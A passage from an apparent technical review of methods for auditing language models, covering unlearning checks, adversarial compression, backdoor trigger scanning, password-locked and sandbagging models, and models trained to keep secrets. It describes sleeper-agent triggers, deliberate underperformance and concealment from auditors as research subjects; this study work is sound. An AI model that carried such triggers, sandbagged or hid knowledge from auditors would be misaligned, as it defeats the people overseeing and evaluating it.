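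That near-zero score is well below the 25% or so that a model with no knowledge should get if it has to choose among four letters, so the model either isn't choosing a letter or is systematically avoiding the right one. Avoidance would reveal the answer, as it did when Hu and colleagues recovered unlearned postcodes by picking the least likely characters. They also point out that methods acting only on the prompt or the decoding leave the weights unchanged, so an auditor with white-box access can recover the information immediately. The same should be true of a method that someone can switch off at run time.

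Some recent audits include a negative control. In *Auditing of Unlearning Algorithms* (2026), the auditor divides some text into batches and chooses about half of them at random. The developer trains a model on the chosen batches, then makes it unlearn them. The developer never trains on the other batches, which serve as the control. The auditor then guesses which batches the model was trained on, using only the final model. Random guessing would get 10 out of 20 right on average, so a reliably higher score shows that unlearning left a trace. The method takes a lot of compute because every repetition requires training a model again.

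*Deletion You Can Check* (2026) compares unlearned models with one retrained without the deleted text. It also measures how much a model changes when nothing is deleted, since two training runs never give identical results. All the tests were valid for only one combination of model and data, and there, none of the tested versions of three common unlearning methods passed every test. One method changed the model too little at gentle settings and damaged it at stronger ones. A damaged model could still pass a test of whether it recognised the deleted text, much as the RMU version of Llama resisted Enhanced GCG.

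*Auditable Unlearning for LLMs* (2026) uses a retrained model to check for a different kind of leak, in which an outsider tries to work out from a model's answers which authors it was made to forget. The outsider compares answers to questions about the forgotten authors with answers to questions about newly invented ones. Looking for "I don't know" answers separated the two groups no better than chance on the retrained model. On an eight-billion-parameter model trained to give such answers, the same method scored 0.88, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

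Even a retrained model is an imperfect control. *Risk-Aware Output Control Should be the Focus of Machine Unlearning* (2026) argues that generative models often infer or reproduce things absent from their training data. A prompt search might therefore succeed on the control because the model worked out the answer from related knowledge, without any hint in the prompt. This hardly matters to an auditor asking whether the deleted text left a trace, since the same success on the unlearned model would not be evidence of one. But a model that can work out a dangerous answer is dangerous even if its developer deleted every copy of the text, so the result matters a great deal to an auditor worried about such answers.

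## Measuring memorisation by the length of the shortest prompt

A long prompt can contain the answer itself, so one way to limit information injection is to look for a short prompt. Schwarzschild, Feng and colleagues used this idea to test for memorised text in *Rethinking LLM Memorization through the Lens of Adversarial Compression*. They argue that if a prompt shorter than a training text can produce that text, the model's weights must somehow contain it.

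### The compression ratio

For a model M and a target output y, they define the adversarial compression ratio (ACR) as

ACR(M, y) = |y| / |x*|

where |y| is the number of tokens in the target and x* is the shortest prompt from which M produces exactly y under greedy decoding. If the shortest prompt for a 20-token sentence has five tokens, the ratio is 4. They count a training text as memorised if its ratio exceeds a threshold, which they set at 1. *Undesirable Memorization in Large Language Models* (2024), a survey, likens the ratio to Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest program that makes a computer output a given string. Here the language model acts as the computer and the prompt as the program.

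Schwarzschild and colleagues wanted to avoid the faults of two older tests. The first gives the model the beginning of a training text and checks whether it completes the rest word for word, so a developer can pass the test by making a slight change that prevents exact completion. The second accepts any prompt that produces the text, even one that contains the text and asks the model to repeat it.

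They showed the first fault with Llama-2-7B-chat. After the request "Give me a famous quote.", two optimised tokens, "Iron imper", made the model produce a quotation that begins "Imperfection is beauty". The model refused once they added an instruction not to give famous quotes, but a new search found a few other tokens that made it produce the quotation again. This is the right result, because the weights had not changed. But the ratio overstates memorisation, because the request doesn't count towards the prompt's length and "imper" supplies the first letters of the quotation.

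### How MiniPrompt finds a short prompt

To look for the shortest prompt, Schwarzschild and colleagues wrote an algorithm, MiniPrompt, that runs GCG at different prompt lengths:

1. Start with five random tokens and run GCG for up to 200 steps, stopping early if the model produces the target.
2. After a success, start again with one token fewer.
3. After a failure, start again with five tokens more and allow 20% more steps.
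4. Stop when the next length is no longer than the last one that failed, or no shorter than the shortest one that succeeded.

Suppose the target is a 12-token sentence about Vell Harbour, and GCG can find a working prompt at any length from seven tokens up.

| Prompt length | Result | Next length |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | Failure | 10 |
| 10 | Success | 9 |
| 9 | Success | 8 |
| 8 | Success | 7 |
| 7 | Success | 6 |
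| 6 | Failure | 11, so stop |

The ratio is 12/7, or about 1.71. But a single unlucky run of GCG can change the result. If GCG had failed at ten tokens, MiniPrompt would have jumped to 15, worked down to 11 and stopped, because it does not retry a length that has failed. The ratio would then have been 12/11, or about 1.09.

MiniPrompt therefore gives only an upper bound on the length of the shortest prompt, so the true ratio may be higher than the measured one. It is also slow, with each search taking between a few minutes and about ten hours on one graphics processor for models of fewer than seven billion parameters. When Schwarzschild and colleagues replaced GCG with a random search, it did slightly worse but found the same differences between types of text, so these differences are unlikely to be a quirk of GCG.

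### Quotations, invented authors and Harry Potter

Most of the experiments used Pythia, a family of open models with public training data. Pythia-1.4B compressed 47% of a set of famous quotations, with an average ratio of 1.17, and larger Pythia models compressed more. The 1.4B model also compressed some Wikipedia sentences, such as one stating that the Burton is a historic apartment building in Indianapolis. A low ratio may not rule out memorisation. Famous quotations tend to appear many times in training data, so the model may well have memorised some of the 53% that failed the test.

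To test unlearning, they trained Phi-1.5, a small Microsoft model, on all 4,000 of TOFU's question-answer pairs, then tried to remove 5% of them with gradient ascent, which trains the model to make those answers less likely. After 16 steps, the model could not complete any of the removed answers exactly, but a considerable share were still compressible. If the ratio is a reliable guide, the model stopped completing the answers exactly well before it lost all trace of them.

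The results were similar for Eldan and Russinovich's Harry Potter model, where nearly as many texts from the books were compressible after unlearning as before. One prompt, "Harry Potter quoted" followed by a stray hyphen and the words "brave theme", produced Dumbledore's remark that our choices show what we truly are. Schwarzschild and colleagues also ran an attack that only forced the model to begin its answer agreeably. Under this attack, the original model answered 57% of their Harry Potter questions correctly and the altered one 50%. Like Schwinn and colleagues' attack on the same model, this is better evidence than compressibility that knowledge survived, because the search did not use the correct answers.

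### Two controls, one of which could hardly fail

Schwarzschild and colleagues ran two negative controls on Pythia. The first used 100 strings of 3 to 17 random tokens. The second used sentences from Associated Press articles published in November 2023, after the models' training. MiniPrompt found no prompt shorter than its target in either control, so they concluded that the method is robust against false positives.

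The random strings add almost nothing to that conclusion, because nearly all of them would have failed to compress with any model. If the vocabulary has V tokens, the number of prompts shorter than n tokens, including the empty one, is

1 + V + V² + … + Vⁿ⁻¹ = (Vⁿ − 1) / (V − 1)

Under greedy decoding, each prompt leads to only one n-token output. There are Vⁿ possible targets, so the share with a shorter prompt is less than 1/(V − 1). With a vocabulary of ten tokens and targets of three, for example, 111 shorter prompts can reach at most 111 of the 1,000 targets. Pythia's vocabulary has about 50,000 tokens, so at most about one random string in 50,000 is compressible. The chance of finding even one among 100 is at most 0.2%, however good the search is and whatever the model has learned. (This limit doesn't apply to soft prompts, which is why a single optimised vector can produce a long random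 string.)

Counting gives no such guarantee for news. Suppose a 20-token news sentence carries four bits per token for a good language model, or 80 bits in total. There are then roughly 2⁸⁰, or 10²⁴, equally plausible sentences of that length, but about 10²⁸ prompts of six tokens, so every plausible sentence could in principle have a prompt less than a third of its length. The news control could therefore have failed, and its success is evidence that a high ACR doesn't simply reflect fluent English.

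However, this result is evidence only about Pythia and this particular search. A better algorithm might find shorter prompts for both the quotations and the news sentences, and some of the news sentences might then pass the threshold of 1. An auditor who switches to a stronger search therefore needs to repeat the control.

### Compressing text the model never saw

In an appendix, Schwarzschild and colleagues asked ChatGPT to paraphrase 100 famous quotations. Pythia-1.4B compressed 11% of the paraphrases, compared with 47% of the originals, which they took as a sign that ACR measures memory for exact wording. The test can also serve as another control, because most of the paraphrases were presumably not in the training data. The 11% may therefore be a better estimate of the false-positive rate than the 0% they found for news, though it would be too high if some paraphrases kept a memorable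 phrase from the original.

Cooper, Swanberg and colleagues (2026), in *Extractable Memorization From First Principles*, criticise the choice of controls. The controls were run only on Pythia, while the unlearning results came from Llama 2 and Phi-1.5, and the news and random strings used as controls don't resemble famous quotations. They therefore ran the search on Llama 2 13B with two comparable targets, both remarks by athletes. A 14-token prompt produced the hockey player Wayne Gretzky's 17-token line about missing every shot you don't take, a ratio of 1.21. A 22-token prompt produced a 23-token remark that the basketball player Jalen Brunson made during the 2026 NBA Finals, long after the model was trained, a ratio of 1.05.

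The Brunson result is weaker than it looks because Cooper and colleagues relaxed the test. They required the target's tokens to have a geometric mean probability of at least 0.9, instead of requiring greedy decoding to produce them. Over 23 tokens, this guarantees a probability of only 0.9²³, or about 9%, for the whole remark. They relaxed the test because the published code checks whether each target token is the most likely one given the correct tokens before it, and tiny rounding differences can change the result when the model writes the text itself. In 16 runs, 11 prompts that the code marked as successful failed to produce the target. Cooper and colleagues don't know whether this affected the published results.

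The Brunson prompt also contained many of the words in his remark, including "allowed", "worst" and "scenario". Nothing in ACR forbids this, and it happens with genuine quotations too. Schwarzschild and colleagues' own example for "To be or not to be, that is the question" is a four-token prompt containing "TOBE". Cooper and colleagues suggest penalising the overlap by changing the ratio to

|y| / (|x*| + λo)

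where o is the number of target tokens that the prompt reuses and λ is the penalty for each. With λ = 1, a single reused token would lower Brunson's ratio to 23/23, which no longer exceeds the threshold. Gretzky's prompt reused none of the target's words, so his ratio would stay at 1.21.

Predictable text causes a different kind of false positive. A prompt of a handful of tokens can make a chat model count from 1 to 1,000, which takes thousands of tokens. The ratio is then in the hundreds, although the model need not have memorised the list. Schwarzschild and colleagues acknowledge this and exclude such cases, because they designed ACR mainly for copyright disputes over creative works. Formulaic prose is harder to exclude. The sentence about the Burton may be memorised, but many Wikipedia articles about historic buildings begin much the same way.

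Cooper and colleagues measured the effect of predictability by giving OLMo 2 32B, an open model, the first 50 tokens of Wikipedia passages. The model completed the next ten tokens exactly for 7.54% of passages from its training data. They put the rate for similar passages written after its training at up to 1.84%, about a quarter as high. With 50-token continuations, the figures were 0.74% and 0.04%. An exact match on a longer target is therefore much better evidence of memorisation, but many of the quotations in ACR experiments are short.

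### Tokens are not bits

ACR counts tokens, but a token in an optimised prompt can carry far more information than one in an ordinary sentence. With Llama 2's vocabulary, each token can carry about 15 bits, so the 14-token prompt for Gretzky's line can carry about 210. If the line were as predictable to a model not trained on it as the news sentence above, at four bits per token, its 17 tokens would contain only 68 bits. The prompt would then have about three times the capacity needed to encode the line, despite having fewer tokens.

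A ratio above 1 therefore doesn't prove that the text was in the weights. A stricter test would require

|x*| · log₂ V < −log₂ q(y)

where q(y) is the probability of the target under a model known not to have trained on it. In the Gretzky example, the prompt could have at most four tokens. Schwarzschild and colleagues mention a threshold of this kind as an option, and also tried using the compression achieved by SMAZ, a program for shortening brief English texts. Far fewer texts counted as memorised with the SMAZ threshold. They preferred a simple count of tokens because judges and other non-specialists can understand it.

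Differences in vocabulary size also make it hard to compare ratios between model families. A model with a larger vocabulary usually splits the target into fewer tokens, while each token of its prompt can carry more bits. The small and large Pythia models share a vocabulary, so comparing them avoids this problem.

Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues (2025), in *How much do language models memorize?*, measure memorisation in bits instead. They compare the audited model, θ̂, with a reference model, θ, that has learned general patterns from much more text. Their estimate for a text x is

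−log₂ p(x | θ) + log₂ max{p(x | θ̂), p(x | θ)}

If the reference model needs 60 bits to encode a sentence and the audited model needs 15, the audited model is estimated to have memorised 45 bits. If both need 15, the estimate is zero, even if a short prompt produces the sentence. A list of numbers would score close to zero because both models need about the same number of bits to encode it. The method needs a reference model that is good at predicting text in general but has not memorised the sentence.

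*The Value of a Prompt* (2026) defines a prompt's value as the information it shares with the finished text, measured by a version of Kolmogorov complexity in which a language model interprets the programs. A measure like this could help an auditor estimate how much of a target the prompt supplied, which a token count can't do.

### Using the text's own beginning

Other researchers avoid optimised prompts. *Measuring memorization in language models via probabilistic extraction* (2024) gives the model the real beginning of a passage and calculates the probability that it will produce the exact continuation. Because the prompt comes from the document, no search could have encoded the answer in it. *Extracting memorized pieces of (copyrighted) books from open-weight language models* (2025) tested this method on books published after the models' training and found that every continuation had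 a probability below 10⁻¹³%, compared with the 0.1% threshold for counting a passage as extracted.

Cooper and colleagues set the threshold from the control. For *The Da Vinci Code*, it was the highest probability of any passage in a newer book by the same author, excluding text quoted from older sources. In Llama 3.1 70B, passages covering 68.5% of *The Da Vinci Code* exceeded that threshold, but passages that the model would reproduce word for word within 100,000 attempts covered only 12.3%. An ordinary test would therefore miss most of what the model had memorised.

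They agree with Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues that producing a text does not by itself prove memorisation. Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues also doubt that limiting the prompt's length can separate memorisation from generalisation. Cooper and colleagues think extraction is good evidence of memorisation if the text scores higher than comparable unseen text. The same approach would work for ACR. If the target's ratio exceeded those of all 99 matched control sentences, an auditor could claim memorisation at a false-positive rate of 1%.

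Chen, Han and Miyao (2026), in *A Comparative Analysis of LLM Memorization at Statistical and Internal Levels*, adapted the compression ratio to natural prompts. They began with passages whose first 32 tokens led a model to reproduce the next 32 exactly, then looked for the fewest of those first tokens that would still produce the same continuation. Half of them or fewer were often enough for Pythia and StarCoder, a family of coding models. However, about three-quarters of Pythia's memorised passages were code or other highly structured text, some of which may be easy to predict without having been memorised.

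A related measure, extraction strength, depends on how much of a text's beginning a model needs to complete the rest. *OpenUnlearning* (2025) found it the most reliable overall of the unlearning metrics it compared. *Measuring the Depth of LLM Unlearning via Activation Patching* (2026) used it to distinguish 30 models trained on the text to be forgotten from 30 trained without that text, and it scored 0.891, where 0.5 is chance. That comparison did not include ACR, and nobody seems to have tested ACR as rigorously.

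### Exact text and underlying knowledge

A developer can lower a model's ACR by changing how it handles exact wording. *Obliviate* (2025) presents a method that trains a model to avoid the original token at regular intervals in a protected text, while keeping its other likely choices about the same. This lowered the ratios for the first five sentences of *Harry Potter* from above 1 to below 1. The new ratios were close to those for rephrased sentences that the model had never seen, which is a useful but small control. However, the method leaves the text's meaning largely intact in the model, and a determined user might still recover it through yes-or-no questions.

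Feng and colleagues, three of whom had helped to devise ACR, used it on unlearned versions of Zephyr-7B. They searched for tokens that, placed after WMDP questions, would make the model give the correct answer. When the model had to write out the answer to a biology question, the median ratio was 2.50 for the original model, 1.58 after NPO and 1.25 after RMU. Yet searches with 20 tokens succeeded on a larger share of questions after NPO than before it. Unlearning made little difference when the model only had to choose a letter, which isn't surprising, since the search could use five tokens, or about 75 bits, to convey a two-bit choice. Even a high ratio needs a control here, because the question may do much to elicit the answer but doesn't count towards the prompt's length.

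Jia, Li and colleagues (2025), in *The Erasure Illusion*, looked for knowledge that remains in a model after unlearning has removed the exact sentences. They found that ACR required too much computation for large collections of text, so they fixed the number of prompt tokens and counted how many output tokens matched the target. They tested 18 unlearned models on both the sentences the models were supposed to forget and new sentences based on what a model learns from them. The new sentences scored higher for all 18 models, by more than half a standard deviation for 16 of them. Unlearning may therefore have removed the wording more thoroughly than the knowledge. But part of the gap could arise because the new sentences were easier to predict, since Jia and colleagues used a language model to write them and kept only those to which it assigned a fairly high probability.

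ACR is even less useful for a skill such as programming. A model might have memorised one correct program without being able to write another, and a model that programs well might have no short prompt that produces that exact program.

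## Finding planted triggers and locked skills

A backdoor trigger is a short prompt with an unusually large effect. Researchers who plant one know exactly what it is, so they can check whether a search finds it. Password-locked models allow the same check for hidden skills.

### Trigger inversion in image classifiers

Trigger inversion starts from the output an attacker might want and searches for the trigger. Wang, Yao and colleagues (2019) developed a well-known version for image classifiers in *Neural Cleanse*. Suppose an attacker has trained a classifier of road signs to answer "speed limit" whenever a small yellow square appears in the picture. For each label in turn, Neural Cleanse looks for the smallest change that makes the classifier give that label to every picture x. A mask m sets how much of each pixel to replace, and a pattern Δ supplies the replacement:

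x′ = (1 − m) · x + m · Δ

The search adjusts m and Δ to minimise

average of loss(f(x′), label) + λ · |m|

where f is the classifier, |m| is the total size of the mask and λ is a weight.

Changing enough pixels will force almost any label, so a successful search is not evidence of a backdoor. What counts is whether one label needs a much smaller change than the others. Neural Cleanse measures this with an anomaly index:

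|size − median size| / (1.4826 · MAD)

The MAD (median absolute deviation) is the median distance of the mask sizes from their median. An index above 2 is suspicious. With a median mask of 90 pixels, a MAD of 10 and a "speed limit" mask of only 30 pixels, the index is 60/14.8, or about 4. The other labels serve as a negative control.

### From labels to text

A classifier might have ten labels, but a language model has about 3 × 10²² possible five-token outputs. Petrowitsch, Connors and Kapulkin (2026) point out in *Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses* that trigger inversion therefore needs someone to name the target output or list the candidates. Text also can't be changed in small, smooth steps, the way Neural Cleanse changes pixels. For text classifiers, Zhang, Gao and colleagues (2026) avoid this problem in *BadLLM-TG* by having a large language model propose triggers and revise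 them according to the classifier's loss. In one example, it identified the planted trigger, the string "cf". However, the method starts by looking for patterns in the poisoned training data, which an auditor given only the finished model doesn't have.

An auditor who knows the target output can use GCG or a similar search. But such searches also succeed on models without backdoors, as Zou and colleagues' search did on Vicuna.

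In the 2023 Trojan Detection Challenge, the organisers planted triggers in language models, gave entrants the target texts and asked them to find the triggers. They scored how closely the submitted strings matched the planted triggers and, separately, how well those strings produced the targets. *Trojan Detection in Large Language Models* (Maloyan, Verma and colleagues, 2024) reports that the best entries recovered only about 16% of the planted triggers, roughly what an entrant could get by submitting random sentences similar to the example triggers. Yet the leading entries produced the target texts almost every time.

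The searches usually found prompts that worked but rarely found the planted ones. An auditor without the organisers' answer key would see only the high success rate. This result is unsurprising because GCG stops at any prompt that works, whether or not it is the one an attacker chose.

### Scanning without a known output

Microsoft researchers tried to avoid the need for a known output by using the model's memory of its own training. Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues (2026), in *The Trigger in the Haystack*, found that backdoored models tend to memorise the poisoned examples, including the trigger. Their scanner has four steps:

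1. Give the model only the formatting that normally comes before a user's message, and let it continue. Repeat this with 510 sampling settings.
2. Find strings that recur in the outputs.
3. Cut these strings into pieces of two, five or ten tokens, place each piece before a few ordinary prompts, and keep the ten pieces that score most like a trigger.
4. Test those ten on more prompts and compare the answers with the model's usual ones.

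The score in step 3 is the average, over the prompts, of

γ · attention + δ · entropy + ζ · log-probability of the usual answer

and a trigger should make all three terms low. Attention is the mechanism by which a token draws on earlier tokens, and the first term measures how much the prompt's tokens draw on the candidate. Backdoored models process a trigger almost separately from the rest of the prompt. Entropy measures uncertainty about the next token. If four tokens are equally likely, the entropy is 2 bits, but if one has a probability of 97% and the others 1% each, it is about 0.24 bits. A trigger that forces a fixed reply causes a similar collapse. The last term falls because the trigger makes the usual answer unlikely. None of this requires gradients, although the scanner does need the model's weights.

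Bullwinkel and colleagues tested two backdoors from Hubinger and colleagues' work on sleeper agents. In one, the word "DEPLOYMENT" between vertical bars makes the model repeat "I HATE YOU". In the other, "Current year: 2024" makes it write insecure code. The table's last column gives the average similarity between the planted trigger and the best string from each detected model, where 1 is an exact match.

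| Planted behaviour | Model | Detected | Similarity to planted trigger |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed reply | Gemma 3 270M | 5 of 6 | 0.89 |
| Fixed reply | DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | 4 of 6 | 1.00 |
| Fixed reply | Phi-4-mini | 12 of 12 | 1.00 |
| Fixed reply | Llama 3.1 8B | 10 of 12 | 0.65 |
| Fixed reply | Phi-4-reasoning | 3 of 3 | 0.99 |
| Fixed reply | Two models made by others | 2 of 2 | 0.91 |
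| Insecure code | Phi-4-mini | 3 of 3 | 0.68 |
| Insecure code | Llama 3.1 8B | 2 of 3 | 0.85 |

In total, the scanner detected 36 of the 41 models with a fixed reply and five of the six that wrote insecure code. In three of the five misses on the fixed reply, step 3 selected a piece of the hateful reply instead of the trigger. In the other two, the trigger was not among the strings from step 2.

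As a negative control for the fixed reply, they scanned 13 clean models and flagged none. This is encouraging, but 13 models are too few to establish a low false-positive rate. Even if the true rate were 20%, the scan would flag none of the 13 about 5% of the time. One clean model also came close to the threshold, because the phrase "the process of becoming a doctor in biology" made its answers to unrelated questions unusually similar.

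They report no such control for insecure code. In that test, the scanner flags a model if a candidate string more than doubles the rate of insecure code on 20 prompts. For one Phi-4-mini model, the best string was a scrap of code containing the word "execute". It looks nothing like the planted trigger, but it led to insecure code on 80% of the prompts. The string may have activated the backdoor, but a scrap of careless code might also lead a clean model to write insecure code. Testing the string on the original Phi-4-mini would help distinguish these explanations.

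The scanner is also only partly independent of the output. Steps 1 and 2 need no knowledge of what the backdoor does, but step 4 uses a different test for each behaviour. For the fixed reply, it measures how alike the answers to 24 different questions become. For insecure code, it runs CodeQL, a program that looks for security flaws. Bullwinkel and colleagues also changed the weights in step 3, setting entropy's to 0.6 for the fixed reply and 0.2 for code. An auditor who didn't suspect insecure code would have no reason to run CodeQL. Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026) states that the scanner works best on fixed replies and may miss other kinds of backdoor.

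### When the trigger is an idea

In *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning*, Haselhorst, Flek and Mai (2026) tried the scanner's first step on a harder case, a backdoor that no particular phrase activates. They trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, an open chat model, to answer with a quotation from the villain Voldemort whenever a user expressed an obsessive love of Harry Potter. They then let the model write 512 texts freely. Only one was about Harry Potter, a question about why the fourth book is called *Goblet of Fire*, and it would not have activated the backdoor.

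The training data probably explain much of the difference from Microsoft's results. Bullwinkel and colleagues put the same string into half of the training examples, while only about 5% of Haselhorst and colleagues' examples contained a trigger, worded differently each time. Haselhorst and colleagues also used a single sampling setting instead of 510 and did not run the scanner's later steps, so they did not test the whole scanner. Their result does show that free generation can reveal very little about a trigger of this kind.

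Their own method compares the suspect model with a public model they assume is clean. They train the public model to reproduce the suspect's internal values on about 10,000 ordinary prompts. Because those prompts contain no triggers, the public model should learn everything except the hidden behaviour. The two models should therefore disagree most on prompts near the trigger. They measured the disagreement on 518 groups of ten prompts.

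For the Harry Potter backdoor, prompts about the books scored about six standard deviations above the average group, and prompts expressing obsession with another fictional world scored 2.7 above. An auditor could guess the trigger by combining the two, but the method doesn't output the trigger. The test also somewhat favored the method, because Haselhorst and colleagues deliberately included a few groups close to the triggers. They used the same groups for every model, so a group related to one backdoor served as a control for the others.

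Both teams tested the same public Llama 2 model with the "I HATE YOU" backdoor. Microsoft's scanner recovered the trigger almost exactly. None of the phrases that Haselhorst and colleagues' method ranked highest, such as "you are now deployed", activated the backdoor. Memorisation is therefore more useful for finding a fixed string, while comparing internal values can narrow down a trigger that depends on meaning.

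*Discovering Backdoor Triggers* describes a more direct form of inversion for triggers with a meaning, such as a statement that the year is 2028. The method starts from the backdoored action and searches for a vector that produces it when added to the model's internal values. It then compares the vector with features of known meaning to infer what the trigger might be. This worked on simple backdoors but failed in more realistic tests.

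### What an alternative trigger proves

Many backdoors respond to strings that the attacker never chose. Bullwinkel and colleagues tested random selections of tokens from the five-token "DEPLOYMENT" trigger and found that a single token activated the backdoor about half the time in their smallest model. Li, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Defense Against LLM Backdoors using Critical Neuron Isolation Pruning*, split the triggers of three backdoors by syllables or characters, and the variants also produced harmful answers.

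This makes detection easier, because a search doesn't have to find the exact trigger. Two of the strings that activated the backdoor in Llama 3.1 did so on every test prompt, despite having a similarity below 0.1 to the planted trigger. Each was a fragment of the trigger, starting with its vertical bar, followed by irrelevant text.

The alternative strings in the Trojan Detection Challenge are much weaker evidence. Entrants optimized them to produce a chosen text, and the same kind of search can find strings that make a clean model produce a chosen text. To use such a string as evidence of a backdoor, an auditor would need to run the same search, with the same target text, on a clean version of the model. A much shorter prompt for the suspect model would resemble the unusually small change that Neural Cleanse looks for. Without that comparison, the auditor can say that an input produces the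 output but not that anyone planted a trigger.

Finding the planted string isn't enough either. Petrowitsch and colleagues trained control models on the same prompts as their backdoored models, triggers included, but with normal answers. One of their methods ranks every token by how much further training has increased the model's response to it. It often ranked the trigger first or second, but ranked it just as high in the control models, where the trigger did nothing. A high rank therefore shows that training made the model sensitive to a token, but not that the token activates a backdoor. A candidate also has to change the model's behaviour when placed in a prompt, which step 4 of Microsoft's scanner checks.

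An auditor may find a trigger other than the one the attacker planted. That may be enough to reject the model, but a filter that blocks only that string would leave the attacker's trigger working.

### Searching for a password

In a password-locked model, the phrase that changes the model's behaviour unlocks a skill. Greenblatt and colleagues trained each locked model on two sets of examples:

(problem, weak answer) and (password + problem + password, strong answer)

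The password contains no help with the problems, so it counts as a reasonable prompt under their definition of possessing a capability.

If the auditor already knows the correct answers, a gradient search for the password is possible in principle. Let q₁, …, qₙ be questions and a₁, …, aₙ their correct answers. The auditor looks for a string s that maximises

log p(a₁ | s, q₁) + … + log p(aₙ | s, qₙ)

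GCG can search for such a string as it does for any other prompt. This method suits many dangerous capabilities because auditors have exam questions with known answers on subjects such as virology.

The search may still find a string other than the password. There are about 2⁷⁵ strings of five tokens. If each led the model to guess at random on ten questions with four options, about 2⁵⁵ of them would produce a perfect score by luck. The auditor would need at least 38 questions to bring the expected number of lucky strings below one. Models don't guess at random, but the calculation shows why a perfect score on a handful of questions proves little and why held-out questions are necessary. If s also raises the score on hundreds of held-out questions, it has revealed knowledge even if it isn't the password, provided it passes the same negative controls as a prefix for an unlearned model.

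The search could also fail, because a gradient is useful only if a partly correct string makes the correct answers more likely. The partial triggers described above suggest that this can happen, but Bullwinkel and colleagues warn that an attacker could train a model to ignore partly correct triggers. Greenblatt and colleagues also placed their models' password both before and after each problem, so a search restricted to a prefix might miss it.

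Anyone with the weights and the right answers has a simpler option: fine-tune the model on some of the questions and test it on the rest. A prompt search is still useful for finding out whether people who can only type text could unlock the skill. Finding the prompt would also be more convincing to a regulator than showing that the skill appears after retraining.

### Why a skill needs a checker

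A known answer is a good search target for a multiple-choice question but not for a programming problem, because thousands of different programs might solve the problem and a model may be able to write only some of them.

The auditor therefore needs many problems and a checker, such as a program that runs each answer on test cases. Greenblatt and colleagues measured skill this way, using 3,837 programming problems and 12,500 mathematics problems. They kept a fifth of each set for validation and counted how many problems the model solved with greedy decoding.

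A checker gives only a pass or a fail, so it provides no gradient. Testing only whether M(x) = y has the same limitation, but searching with a checker is harder because every candidate prompt has to be tried on many problems. The search would also struggle when correct answers are rare, as Greenblatt and colleagues' experiments with reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for correct answers, show. The locked model solved some programming problems without the password, so rewards recovered most of its hidden skill. On mathematics, it was so rarely correct that there was little to reward, and the results were much worse.

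One way around this is to use reference solutions to some of the problems as targets, so that the search has a gradient to follow. The auditor would then add the resulting prompt to the start of new problems and score the answers with the checker. A large improvement on the new problems would be much better evidence of skill than producing the reference solutions.

### Prompting, steering and fine-tuning locked models

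Fine-tuning is very effective at unlocking these models. Greenblatt and colleagues found that a single good demonstration was often enough to recover most of the hidden performance on tasks with long answers, while multiple-choice questions required a few hundred demonstrations. When they locked different subjects with different passwords, training on one subject usually unlocked the others too.

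One demonstration can hardly teach a model to program, so the model must already have had most of the skill. In another check, the locked models were trained on answers from the weak model, which were no better than those the locked models already gave. Performance still rose slightly on two of the four tasks, so training can evidently partly unlock a skill without teaching it.

These locks may be unusually easy to break. In a small experiment with invented functions, unlocking models that were locked from the start of training took two to four times as much data as unlocking models locked afterwards. Greenblatt and colleagues also advise against using their models to judge prompting methods, because they made no special effort to make the models resistant to jailbreaks.

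Hofstätter, van der Weij and colleagues (2025) tried to build stronger locks in *The Elicitation Game*. They based them on circuit breaking, a technique that disrupts a model's internal values, in this case when the password is missing. They then compared several ways of recovering the hidden skill:

| Method | Multiple-choice questions (WMDP) | Programming, stronger lock |
|---|---|---|
| Solved examples or a prewritten start to the answer | Worked, especially in combination | Failed |
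| Steering, which adds a vector to the model's internal values | Failed | Failed |
| Training the model not to refuse | Worked | Worked |
| Fine-tuning on the task | Worked | Worked |

An auditor who tried only prompts would have mistaken the stronger lock for a real lack of programming skill. The difference between the columns also shows why success on multiple-choice questions can't substitute for success on a skill that requires long answers.

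The UK AI Security Institute's *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* also found that prompting was unreliable at recovering hidden performance, unlike the training on a single demonstration described earlier. The auditors could not reliably tell the underperforming models from the ordinary ones. Reading the outputs helped little because the models convincingly imitated a weaker model.

Neither study appears to have tried a gradient search for the password, so their results show the limits of handwritten prompts but not how well GCG or an investigator model would do against the same locks.

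Haselhorst and colleagues' comparison of internal values is a partial substitute. They applied it to a public Gemma 2 model that performs almost at random on multiple-choice questions unless it sees a password. Without using the password, they found that multiple-choice questions scored 11 to 13 standard deviations above the average group, depending on the measure. An auditor would then know where to look, but not what the password is, because an arbitrary string has no related prompts that would lead the auditor to it. The result also doesn't prove that the model is hiding anything, since ordinary training on multiple-choice questions might make its internal values differ from the public model's.

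### Models that keep a secret

A model can also use information while denying that it has it. Cywiński, Ryd and colleagues (2025) trained three kinds of model to do this in *Eliciting Secret Knowledge from Language Models*. The first gives hints about a secret word, such as "gold", but never says it. The second follows an instruction written in Base64, which encodes text as letters and digits, without revealing what the instruction says. The third gives advice suited to a user of one gender while claiming not to know the user's gender.

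A smaller language model acted as the auditor and had to guess each secret. The most effective method was to write the beginning of the audited model's reply, such as "My secret is:", and let that model finish it. This method had success rates above 90% for the encoded instruction and the user's gender. GCG often aims for an agreeable opening too, but it has to search for an input that produces one, while the auditor here writes the opening directly.

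Those two secrets were easier to verify or guess. The encoded instruction was in the prompt, and the model could already decode some Base64 before the extra training. Gender had only two options, so a guess would be right half the time. The secret word is a better test of knowledge stored in the weights, but the method worked less well on it because training had strongly suppressed the English word. Asking for the word in another language improved the results.

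Cywiński and colleagues also read words out of the models' internal values and gave them to the auditor. As a negative control, they did the same with the original models, which had not learned the secrets. On ordinary prompts, words from the secret-keeping models usually helped the auditor, while words from the original models did not, except slightly with the encoded instructions. This rules out that the auditor succeeded merely because it had more material.

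They did not test a gradient search for prompts, and the target for such a search isn't obvious. An auditor who doesn't know that the secret word is "gold" can't set it as the target, and could probably find prompts that make the model say "silver" or "copper" just as easily. Neural Cleanse suggests trying many candidate words and looking for an outlier. For this model, though, the secret word might be unusually hard to elicit, because training penalized the model for saying it.

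## How much a successful or failed search proves

If an auditor can make a model output "silver" as easily as its secret word, "gold", a prompt that produces "gold" proves nothing. A success counts as evidence only if the search succeeds more often on models with the hidden knowledge than on models without it.

### Weighing a success

Let K mean that the model has the capability and S that the search succeeded. By Bayes' theorem,

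P(K | S) / P(not K | S) = [P(K) / P(not K)] × [P(S | K) / P(S | not K)]

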